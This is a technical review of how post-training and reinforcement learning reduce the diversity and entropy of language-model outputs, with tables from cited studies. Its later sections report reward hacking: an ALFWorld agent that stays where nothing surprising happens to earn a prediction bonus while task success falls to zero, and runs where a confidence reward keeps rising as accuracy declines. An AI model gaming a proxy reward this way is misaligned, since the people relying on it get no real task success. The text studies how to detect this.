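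A model's average rating, like its expected reward, stays the same when it stops giving some of its equally good answers. If a model that wrote 16 different stories equally often, all deserving 8 out of 10, begins to write only one of them, every rating is still 8. The chance that two of its stories are identical rises from 1 in 16 to certainty, but someone who reads only one story per prompt cannot detect this.

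The probability a model assigns to an output carries information about variety, because the average negative logarithm of that probability across the model's outputs is the entropy. Quality ratings do not include this probability.

*Evaluation Blindness* cites a case from Pandey (2026) in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while its output diversity fell to less than a sixth of its starting value.

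### What a baseline needs

How much a model should vary depends on the task. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people. They divide the chance that two of a model's answers to a prompt match by the chance that two people's answers match, using average similarity where exact matches are too rare. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people do. On surveys, three of the four models they tested began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model was more varied than human programmers. Losing some variability would bring such a model closer to the human level.

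An alarm during training needs a different baseline, made from runs that developers have confirmed are sound using a trusted measure of quality. Variability also falls in sound runs, so the baseline has to record how it normally changes at each stage. Every measurement has to use the same prompts, template, sampling settings, number of samples and embedding model. Where a program can check the answers, developers should also measure diversity among the correct ones separately, as Karouzos and colleagues do, so that they don't mistake a drop in wrong answers for a loss of good ones.

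The baseline also requires sampling repeatedly from one saved model, to show how noisy the measurement is, and training repeatedly with different random seeds, to show how much sound runs differ from one another. Skobelev and colleagues stress that a single trained model can't show this variation between runs. In their experiment with artificial languages, they trained 100 models at each of 100 amounts of data.

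Few developers can afford that many runs, but a handful may not be enough. Suppose five sound runs have an average embedding distance of 0.30 at a given step, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. If the runs are normally distributed, the 95% range for a new sound run extends down to 0.24, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. A new run at 0.25 would therefore be within the range. With 20 runs and the same average and standard deviation, the range would end at 0.26, and 0.25 would count as a real drop. Adding prompts or samples reduces only the measurement noise, so it can't replace more training runs.

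## How post-training reduces the diversity of model outputs

Post-training is everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict ordinary text: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and often RLVR. A post-trained model's answers to a prompt are usually much more alike than those of the base model it started from. The tilting formula shows how optimizing a reward could cause this, but in the most detailed study so far, one line of models lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before its developers optimized any reward.

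### Early reports of mode collapse

Much of the discussion goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture. It reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply every time to some open-ended questions. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favored 97, while an older base model spread its choices fairly evenly. The post's original title blamed RLHF, but it later emerged that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on examples that people rated highly.

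A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 disappeared, and across four prompts the base model was not consistently more varied than the tuned ones. The original post had also reported that text-davinci-002 kept ending a certain story with the narrator walking out. An older base model ended it that way in six of ten attempts, but at a temperature of 0.3, which narrows any model's output. The result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of training on text-davinci-002, but it shows why researchers should run the same test on the base model before attributing repetitive output to training.

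Conjecture also relayed an anecdote about real over-optimization, in which researchers at OpenAI accidentally trained a model too hard against a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, the model's stories ended up at a wedding party. A commenter on the follow-up post pointed out that such a model's word choices might still vary considerably before the story reaches the wedding. Its next-token entropy could then look normal, and only comparing whole stories would show the problem.

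### RLHF and summarization

Kirk and colleagues followed these anecdotes with a controlled comparison of an RLHF model and a supervised one. RLHF made summaries of the same Reddit post more alike, but GPT-4, standing in for human judges, rated the RLHF model higher both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither model had trained on. Diversity dropped sharply even though Kirk and colleagues had set the KL penalty's weight, β, to 0.05 to balance performance against over-optimization.

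They also tried a stronger KL penalty to keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. Performance fell, as expected, but diversity fell too. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which a strong enough penalty returns the model to its starting point. Either the penalties they tried were too weak to restore diversity, or training stopped short of the theoretical optimum, so developers can't assume that a stronger penalty protects diversity.

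When Kirk and colleagues used the reward model to select the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, summaries of different posts stayed as varied in wording and meaning as before, or became more so. Summaries from the RLHF model, which was trained against the reward model, were slightly less varied across posts. The reward model alone therefore can't explain this loss of diversity across posts.

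All of these comparisons begin with a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so they leave out whatever diversity that stage removed.

### Thirteen versions of one model

Karouzos and colleagues (April 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released the training data and a saved model from the end of every training stage. The study covers the base model and three lines of models descended from it, for a total of 13 saved models with 7 billion parameters each.

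- Think models write out their reasoning before answering. Supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
- Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three kinds of training, but their supervised examples came from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or amounts of training.

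For each of 15 tasks, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of up to several hundred prompts and used the mean embedding distance to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. They removed the written reasoning first, so the results describe final answers only. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
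|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's supervised stage started from the Think model, which had just lost 62% of its diversity, rather than from the base model. Training on broader data therefore restored some diversity, leaving a 38% loss. Diversity recovered on 13 of the 15 tasks and fell further on the other two.

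The Think line entered DPO with 38% of the base model's diversity and lost about a tenth of it, while the Instruct line entered with 62% and lost more than a third. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced the Think line's diversity only slightly because little remained. That is only part of the explanation, since the preference data also differed, with the Instruct line's pairs including longer conversations and judgments by GPT models.

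The Think line's early collapse has been attributed to its having only two teachers. This is plausible, because two teachers supply a narrow set of examples to imitate. But the two lines also differ in answer format and starting point, and nobody trained a pair of models that differed only in the number of teachers. One of the teachers, DeepSeek-R1, had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the Think line may have inherited narrowness from another company's reward optimization.

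The RL-Zero models lost little diversity, but they are weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves it, because most of them also hardly improved, and training that barely changes a model will preserve its diversity. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the base model got 56% right on the first attempt and the RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The most informative exception is a version that its developers trained longer on programming. It went from under 2% to 66.5% on a Python test called HumanEval, and its answers as a whole remained about as varied as the base model's.

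The type of reward also seems to affect how much diversity is lost. The version that learned to follow formatting instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and a version that learned programming kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that more specific rewards narrow a model more, but they base this on only a few models.

### Different words for the same content

Variety of meaning fell during post-training, but variety of wording rose on average. Averaged over the 15 tasks, embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the final Think model and 0.11 in the final Instruct model. The effective number of different answers among 16 fell from 3.4 to about 1.8. EAD, which counts distinct runs of words, rose from 0.42 to 0.58 in both lines when the study's task-by-task results are averaged. It fell on only five tasks, which were one kind of news summary, two of the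 math sets and two of the programming sets.

Part of the rise may reflect only less repetition within each answer, but a developer relying on word counts would have concluded that these models were becoming more varied.

The difference was largest on open-ended tasks such as story writing, where the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons.

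The judge saw only one story from each model at a time, so it could not detect repetition across a model's stories. Slocum and colleagues give an example of such repetition. They asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, and it kept writing about a Dr. Amelia, though each story reads well by itself. Raising the temperature to 1.4 produced some variety, but one of the stories broke down into fragments of computer code.

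Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the narrowing. They made the Think models answer without reasoning and report that diversity did not recover on any task, although accuracy dropped by 8 to 32 percentage points on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Their results for summaries don't fit that conclusion. Without reasoning, the final Think model's embedding distance on summaries of Reddit posts doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. This recovery in diversity was a sign of damage, because the share of summaries that the judge preferred to a human-written reference fell from 38% to 13%.

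### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

Some diversity is lost only because post-training removes wrong answers. To separate this from a real loss, Karouzos and colleagues calculated the embedding distance twice, once for all 16 answers and once for only the correct ones. The drop among correct answers is the real loss, and the rest of the drop comes from removing errors.

These are the results for the base model and the final Instruct model, with the last column calculated from the other two:

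| Task | Distance, all answers | Distance, correct answers | Share of loss that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| Instructions with checkable rules (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
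| Python functions (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Real narrowing makes up a similar share of the loss in the Think line, at about 70% on the three math sets, 65% on MBPP and 95% on IFEval. The study's text gives lower shares of 57–64% for mathematics, 83% for IFEval, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The discrepancy is largest for MBPP, where the table implies that 38% is the share from removed errors, so Karouzos and colleagues may have swapped the two parts. If so, real narrowing makes up most of the loss on five of the six tasks, and only HumanEval supports the study's view that training mainly removes errors in programming.

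The HumanEval result is also the least reliable. The base model solved only about 23 of the 164 problems (14%) at least once in 16 attempts, and the calculation requires at least two correct answers per problem. Its figure therefore comes from few problems, probably easy ones with few sensible solutions, whereas the Instruct model's figure comes from nearly all 164. A fair comparison would use only the problems that both models solved.

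Real narrowing makes it less useful to sample several answers and take the most common one, because this improves accuracy only if the attempts make different mistakes. On GSM8K, voting among 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the final Think model's by just 0.4 points. Most of that difference is harmless, since the Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little to gain. Comparing models that start out equally accurate is more informative. In algebra, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning both got about 49% of first attempts right. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied, and it gained 15 points from voting, compared with 7 for the Think model.

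### Useful diversity

Variety among bad answers does not help someone who wants several good ones. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* therefore proposes measuring "effective semantic diversity", the diversity among outputs that meet a quality threshold. According to Karouzos and colleagues, preference-tuned models are more diverse by this measure.

This result and the narrowing of correct answers can both be true. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers to a request, two of them usable, while a tuned model gives five, all usable. Total variety has halved, but the number of different usable answers has risen from two to five. The five may still be more alike in content than the two were, which would lower the average distance among usable answers, because that measure doesn't count how many there are.

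As warning signs of over-optimization, these measures could conflict during the same training run. If the base model rarely succeeds, diversity among usable answers will tend to rise early in training simply because more answers become usable. A later fall would be more informative, since it would mean that the model was losing good answers faster than it was gaining them.

### Similarity between models

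Narrowing also reduces the differences between models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), as cited by Karouzos and colleagues, found that aligned models' outputs are highly homogeneous across a wide range of model families and sizes. This makes comparing a new model with its competitors less useful as a check. If all of them have narrowed toward the same answers, a new model that has done the same will look normal. The model's own base version and answers written by people are better references.

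### Models that are too diverse

Models can also be too diverse compared with people. The models that Skobelev and colleagues tested in September 2026 were mostly too uniform on opinion surveys. But on programming problems, both Qwen models wrote more varied programs than people did, while both Gemma models wrote less varied ones.

A model that is still learning can be too uniform or too diverse. Suppose people split evenly on a yes-or-no question, so that two of them agree half the time. If one training run learns a 60–40 split and another learns 40–60, their average is exactly right, but two answers from the same model agree 52% of the time. Random errors in training therefore make models too uniform on average. A model's starting point can instead make it too diverse. If people split 80–20, two of them agree 68% of the time, but two answers from a model that still chooses evenly agree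 only 50% of the time.

Enough supervised fine-tuning on human answers corrected both faults. On the surveys, after about 3,000 examples, every model's typical match rate (the chance that two of its answers agree) was within 10% of the human rate. On the programming problems, the Qwen models became less varied and the Gemma models more varied, which brought all four closer to the human level. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between a model's match rate and the human rate cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the two answer distributions. If the divergence is 0.01 nats, the gap is at most 10 percentage points.

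Diversity did not always move steadily toward the target. One Qwen model began close to the human level on the surveys. Early in fine-tuning, its answers to one survey became so uniform that they matched each other 2.22 times as often as people's answers did, but their diversity recovered as the training data grew. Stopping training when diversity fell would have ended this run at its worst point, when the remedy was more data of the same kind.

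This result is consistent with the Think line's collapse, because supervised fine-tuning moves a model's diversity toward that of its examples. Examples from thousands of survey respondents are much more diverse than examples from two language models. A loss of diversity at this stage may only mean that the model has learned its examples well.

### What this says about over-optimization

Supervised fine-tuning on fixed examples has no proxy reward to over-optimize, yet it produced the largest loss of diversity in the Olmo 3 study. An alarm that compared the Think model with its base version would have gone off before the developers had optimized any reward. Fine-tuning does mildly optimize human ratings when developers choose examples because people rated them highly, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, which is similar to best-of-n sampling. Still, the Olmo 3 result leaves little doubt that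 an alarm for over-optimization should compare a model's diversity with its level at the start of preference tuning or reinforcement learning, not with that of the base model.

Later stages are a fairer test, and the Olmo 3 results allow a rough one. On six tasks, DPO reduced the Instruct line's diversity by more than 40% of the base model's level. If such a large fall warns of later harm, quality should have dropped in the next stage, reinforcement learning. Quality here is the share of summaries that the judge preferred to a reference, or accuracy on the first attempt.

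| Task | Diversity before DPO | Diversity after DPO | Quality after DPO | Quality after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.22 | 0.08 | 95% | 95% |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.28 | 0.08 | 94% | 95% |
| Algebra | 0.13 | 0.07 | 51% | 71% |
| Geometry | 0.18 | 0.10 | 23% | 43% |
| Trick questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.33 | 0.16 | 8% | 8% |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval) | 0.22 | 0.07 | 33% | 18% |

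Quality dropped on one of the six tasks, CRUXEval, where diversity fell a full stage before accuracy did, as an early indicator should. But diversity also fell before large gains in algebra and geometry. The drop on CRUXEval may also not be over-optimization. Given 16 attempts, the model still found the right output for 76% of the programs, so it had not lost the ability, and the accuracy figures don't show whether the training reward was rising at the time.

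Quality also changed with almost no change in diversity. On GSM8K, DPO lowered the Think model's accuracy from 92% to 85%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 93%. Embedding distance was 0.052 after DPO and 0.051 after reinforcement learning.

Six tasks from one line of models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the tasks are not independent because the same model performed all of them. More fundamentally, the study measured diversity and quality only at the end of each stage. For example, DPO lowered diversity on the Instruct line's algebra problems by almost half and accuracy from 56% to 51%, but either could have fallen first. Kirk and colleagues also compared only finished models. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards offers better data on timing because developers usually log policy entropy at every step.

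## Entropy collapse during reinforcement learning

Training with verifiable rewards often causes entropy collapse, in which policy entropy falls steeply at first and then drifts toward zero. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems and saw entropy drop from about 0.25 nats to nearly zero, mostly within the first 50 steps. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.25 nats when their probabilities are 93% and 7%, and about 0.02 nats when they are 99.7% and 0.3%.

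Accuracy on new problems usually rises during the same steps in which entropy falls, so the fall can't be only a sign of harm. Researchers disagree about whether it limits how much the model can improve during the rest of the run.

### Why entropy falls

Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. Each update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. The effect on entropy depends on how likely those tokens already were.

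Suppose a model chooses among three tokens with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. If one large update multiplies the odds of the most likely token by e, entropy falls to 0.48. If it instead does this for the least likely token, entropy rises to 0.95.

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule for how training changes entropy. Under natural policy gradient, each step changes entropy by about −η·Cov(ln p, A), where η is the learning rate, p is a token's probability and A is its advantage. This is the exponential tilting rule applied to one token at a time. In the ordinary policy gradient, p·A replaces A, so a rare token with a high advantage gets only a weak push and does little to raise entropy.

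The derivation assumes that training can adjust each probability independently, which isn't true of a neural network. Cui and colleagues therefore tested it on Qwen2.5-7B, treating whole answers as the choices. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the rate at which entropy fell. It was larger on easy problems, where the model's most probable answers tend to be right. A fast early fall in entropy may therefore mean only that the model could already solve many of the problems.

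A few tokens account for most of the entropy loss. At the first training step, the average token contributed 0.003 to the covariance, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65.

### Settings that speed or slow the fall

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, compared 19 ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, most of them variants of GRPO. Entropy ended at 0.015 nats when they trained only on tokens with zero or positive advantage, and at 0.88 nats when they trained only on tokens with zero or negative advantage. A model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability, so rewarding those tokens concentrates probability further, while penalizing them spreads it out.

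Clipping changes the balance between these two forces. By default, GRPO stops pushing a token up once its probability is 20% above its value when the model wrote the answer, and stops pushing it down once it is 20% below. The upper limit therefore restrains uncommon tokens but not the most likely ones. A token at 1% can rise to only 1.2% before the next batch, while a token at 90% can't reach its limit, which would be 108%.

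Raising the upper limit to 28%, a change called Clip-Higher, left final entropy at 0.54 nats instead of 0.018. Loosening the lower limit to 28% let the probabilities of uncommon tokens fall further, and entropy ended at 0.016 nats. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern at the level of individual tokens. The upper limit mostly blocked updates that would have raised entropy, while the lower limit mostly blocked updates that would have reduced it.

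Developers often save computation by updating the model several times on one batch of answers. In Jin and colleagues' runs, final entropy was 0.12 nats with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. Under Clip-Higher, extra updates made entropy rise faster, so reusing a batch seems to amplify whichever entropy trend is already present.

The evidence from other groups is mixed. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, also found that repeated updates sped up the collapse and generally lowered test accuracy. Xu and colleagues saw almost the same collapse with one update as with eight, but in their main experiments they gave the single-update runs a learning rate 2.8 times as high, which may have hidden a difference.

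Narrow training data also lowers entropy. Jin and colleagues cut their training set from about 17,000 problems to 616 similar ones, and final entropy fell from 0.12 to 0.024 nats. Average math accuracy rose slightly, from 44.1% to 45.1%. With 616 problems chosen at random, entropy was almost as low, at 0.029, but accuracy was only 41.2%.

### The entropy–performance law

Cui and colleagues make the strongest case that entropy limits performance. They trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. They mostly used GRPO, with three other algorithms for comparison, and included no KL penalty or entropy bonus. On average across 11 runs of 2,400 steps, the models lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their accuracy gains in the first 200 steps. By step 800, they had lost 94% of their entropy and made 93% of their gains.

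Accuracy R and entropy H fitted a simple curve in every run:

R = −a·exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Changing the algorithm did not affect them, and in the Qwen2.5 family they varied smoothly with model size. At zero entropy, the formula gives a ceiling of b − a.

Suppose accuracy is 20% at an entropy of 0.6 nats and 40% at 0.2. These two points give a = 0.33 and b = 0.81, so the ceiling is about 47%. Accuracy rises by 5.8 percentage points as entropy falls from 0.6 to 0.5 nats, but by only 3.5 points as it falls from 0.1 to zero.

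Cui and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200. The typical error was small, at 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. But the formula contains no time variable, so a developer can calculate only the ceiling in advance and needs to know the entropy at a given step to predict accuracy there.

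Any two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will trace a smooth curve when plotted against each other, so a good fit doesn't show that the model gains accuracy by losing entropy. Cui and colleagues' remedies are better evidence because the researchers changed entropy deliberately.

Their first remedy, Clip-Cov, excludes a small random selection of high-covariance tokens from each update. The second, KL-Cov, penalizes changes to the tokens with the highest covariance. After entropy in the ordinary run had leveled off, entropy with KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. Average accuracy on seven math tests rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

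These gains support the claim that collapse holds learning back, but they contradict the law. With a and b fixed, a run with ten times the entropy would have been less accurate. The ceiling therefore applies only to unmodified runs. Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, since other groups have seen different patterns with other models and data.

The law also does not describe over-optimization. Because a is positive, accuracy in the formula always rises as entropy falls. The formula describes a run whose gains are running out. A developer who stopped at step 200 because most of the entropy had gone would have given up about a quarter of the average gain without avoiding any harm.

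### Similar accuracy at very different entropies

Jin and colleagues tested whether accuracy can rise without a loss of entropy. They measured the starting model's entropy at 0.37 nats, then added an entropy bonus that grew stronger whenever entropy was below that level. Entropy dipped, recovered and fluctuated around its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 10% to 34%. A run without the bonus reached 31%.

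The table shows some of their other results. The math columns are averages over five tests, with 64 attempts at each problem.

| Training | Final entropy (nats) | Average math accuracy | Math problems solved at least once | Average coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.37 | 20.4% | 68.4% | 3.6% |
| Zero or positive advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% | 10.9% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 12.4% |
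| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 7.9% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.21 | 45.0% | 75.8% | 7.9% |
| Entropy held near its starting level | 0.31 | 45.4% | 73.8% | 6.3% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.54 | 44.0% | 73.8% | 5.9% |
| Zero or negative advantages only | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% | 3.6% |

Final entropy varied by a factor of 60 across the 19 runs, but average math accuracy stayed between 42% and 46% in all of them. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.06. Entropy was much more closely related to the share of problems that a model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Models with collapsed entropy were about as accurate on average, but they gained less from extra attempts.

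Jin and colleagues measured entropy at the end of training but reported accuracy for the best saved model, which they chose using one of the five math tests. If performance fell late in a run, the reported accuracy might not show it.

The relationship also varied from task to task. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, so the model wrote better code when its entropy was lower, even though it had trained only on mathematics. The correlation was +0.63 on IF-Eval, an instruction-following test, and ranged from −0.15 to +0.42 on the math tests. A low-entropy alarm could therefore correctly signal a decline in one ability but be a false alarm for another in the same model.

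He et al. are more worried about collapse. In models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, they found that faster collapse generally went with worse test results. A stronger entropy bonus kept entropy higher and improved accuracy. When they had the model generate its training answers at a temperature of 0.6 instead of 1.0, entropy either started very low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps, and learning slowed and then stalled.

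These results make a good case for preventing collapse in some runs. They are weaker evidence that low entropy caused the poor results, because temperature, repeated updates and entropy bonuses can all affect learning in ways unrelated to entropy. In the same study, larger batches and more answers per prompt had little effect on entropy.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Jin and colleagues tested whether a model assigns higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally did before training. Training with GRPO raised the probabilities of both kinds of answer and narrowed the gap between them, so the model's confidence increased but became a weaker indicator of whether an answer was correct.

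The researchers then varied the entropy bonus. A negative bonus, which pushes entropy down, made both overconfidence and collapse worse, and positive bonuses reduced them. Across the four settings tested, the more overconfident the model was, the more severe its collapse. This is a small sample from one model, but because the researchers controlled entropy directly, it is stronger evidence than a correlation between unrelated runs.

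This kind of harm doesn't show up in average accuracy. It matters when a developer uses the model's confidence to choose among several answers or to decide which answers a person should check.

### Rewarding low entropy directly

In *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for confidence, measured as low entropy, without using correct answers. Qwen, Mistral and Llama models improved, though this training should have made them worse from the start if low entropy were harmful in itself. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 11% to 27% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A reward for putting answers in the right format raised it only to 16%, so formatting doesn't explain the whole gain.

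However, the models were mostly tested on the same problems they had trained on. The exception was GSM8K, which has separate training and test questions. There, three of the six models scored higher with the confidence reward than with the format reward, and the other three scored slightly lower. The only large difference was for Mistral, which scored 49% with the confidence reward and 39% with the format reward.

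*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when such training continues. It tests three rewards for confidence on Qwen base models, all of which reduce policy entropy. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, then eventually fell below its level before training. Some runs broke down completely, with huge updates and suddenly very short answers.

Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved only a little. As training went on, the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often appear where a model revises its reasoning. Instruction-tuned models gained little or got worse, while Qwen2.5-Math improved throughout training. The effect of reducing entropy therefore depends on both the starting model and the length of training.

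The runs in which accuracy rose and then fell are clear cases of over-optimization, because training kept raising the proxy reward, confidence, while accuracy declined. They also support the causal claim that excessive narrowing can do damage. But falling entropy is not a useful early warning in these runs, because training aims to lower entropy, so it falls from the first step and throughout both the improvement and the decline.

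### Entropy explosion

Entropy can also rise too far. In an entropy explosion, a model's choices become so random that the training signal no longer distinguishes the ones that led to success. Cui and colleagues caused an entropy explosion by using an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01. Weights of 0.001 and below had little effect, and a weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve on their other baselines.

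*Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a less extreme version when training Qwen3-8B-Base with Clip-Higher. Entropy rose sharply between steps 10 and 80 and stayed high and unstable after step 100, while accuracy leveled off. Collapse was still the worse outcome in these tests. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32% with the usual upper clipping limit of 20%, compared with 41% at a limit of 26%.

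Policy entropy was high even as the model's reasoning became more uniform. Early in training, the uncertain points in its answers often involved words such as "wait" and "perhaps", but by step 80, formulaic words such as "so" and "let" had become dominant. A developer watching only for a fall in entropy would have missed this loss of variety.

Wu and colleagues traced the surge mainly to answers with negative advantages, consistent with Jin and colleagues' experiment on negative advantages alone. To remedy it, Wu and colleagues changed the baseline that GRPO subtracts from each reward. With their setting of 0.4, the model learns only from its correct answers when it solves a problem at most 60% of the time, and only from its mistakes when it solves the problem more often. This reinforces rare successes on hard problems without penalizing the failed attempts. Accuracy improved even though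 about 80% of answers had no effect on training.

Other methods adjust training as entropy changes. Jin and colleagues reduced the weight of positive-advantage tokens whenever entropy fell below 0.2 nats, and got the highest average math accuracy of their 19 runs, at 45.7%. Xu and colleagues estimate how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then rescale the two groups so that their totals are equal. If the increases total 3 units and the decreases 9, the method multiplies the increases by 1.5 and the decreases by 0.5, so that both total 4.5.

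Once a developer uses such a method, entropy partly reflects the controller's target, so steady entropy shows that the controller is working but reveals much less about the model.

### Low-entropy runs that kept improving

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes both harmful and productive falls in entropy. In the first version of a model trained to search for information, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. The model's attempts at each question became alike and earned similar rewards, which gave GRPO little signal to train the model on. The run continued without obvious error, but the model stopped improving.

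A later version that used Clip-Cov kept entropy much higher, though it still declined slowly, from about 0.73 nats toward 0.64. Accuracy improved during this decline, rising between steps 500 and 750 by 8.4 percentage points on one set of factual questions and by 5.6 on another.

Verma's most useful example comes from a different model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. Entropy fell to between 0.05 and 0.08 nats, about as low as in the failed search run. Verma first called the training wasted, but changed that judgment because accuracy on held-out problems was still rising in one run. A rule that stopped training at low entropy would have ended that run too early.

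The numbers from the two models are not strictly comparable. Verma warns that entropy has a different scale on each task, which is another reason not to use one threshold everywhere. The runs also come from a single practitioner, so they show that productive low entropy is possible but not how common it is.

Verma recommends checking entropy alongside held-out accuracy, the variety of successful attempts and the spread of rewards. If entropy falls while accuracy climbs and rewards still vary, training should continue. If all four measures have flattened or fallen, further training is probably pointless.

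### What entropy collapse predicts

Entropy collapse is a fairly good sign that a model has stopped exploring. The mechanism is clear, and the collapsed models in Jin and colleagues' work solved fewer problems across 64 attempts. Collapse is also a reason to distrust a model's confidence. Both issues deserve attention even when average accuracy looks good.

Entropy collapse is a poor guide to average accuracy and an even worse guide to whether the reward is flawed. Most of these experiments used programs that check answers against known solutions, and entropy still collapsed.

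Stable entropy does not rule out reward hacking either. He et al. tried a reward calculation that ignored answers cut off by the length limit. Accuracy among finished answers kept rising, but more and more answers ran past the limit and overall accuracy fell, which they regard as a form of reward hacking. An entropy controller with a target of 0.2 nats was running throughout. A developer could have seen the problem in the share of unfinished answers, but one waiting for entropy to collapse would have had no warning.

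## Whether variability falls before reward hacking begins

A proper test of whether variability falls before reward hacking begins would track variability, proxy reward and gold reward throughout the same training run, and compare the results with runs without reward hacking. No available study settles the question, though one comes fairly close and several others measure part of what is needed.

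### An agent rewarded for predicting what it sees

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) recorded entropy, a flawed reward and task success in the same runs. The agents were language models playing ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks with a limit of 50 steps. Success is rare early in training, so Wang added a small bonus for correctly predicting the next observation.

The bonus could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total, compared with 10 for completing the task. But GRPO scales rewards by their spread within a group, so when every attempt fails, tiny differences in the bonus can dominate the advantages. Bonuses of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 become advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and bonuses a tenth as large would give the same advantages. The agents learned to stay where nothing surprising happened, and prediction accuracy approached 100% as success fell to zero.

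| Model size (parameters) | Highest success rate | Success starts to fall | Success reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19% at step 15 | Step 15–20 | Step 30 |
| 4 billion | 34% at step 25 | About step 45 | Step 85 |
| 8 billion | 41% at step 20 | About step 48 | Step 65 |

Wang used four collapsed runs to design an alarm, then tested it unchanged on other runs. The alarm goes off when entropy has declined, prediction accuracy is at least 95% and episodes last at least 95% of the time limit. It went off 73, 53 and 13 steps before three further collapses, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs.

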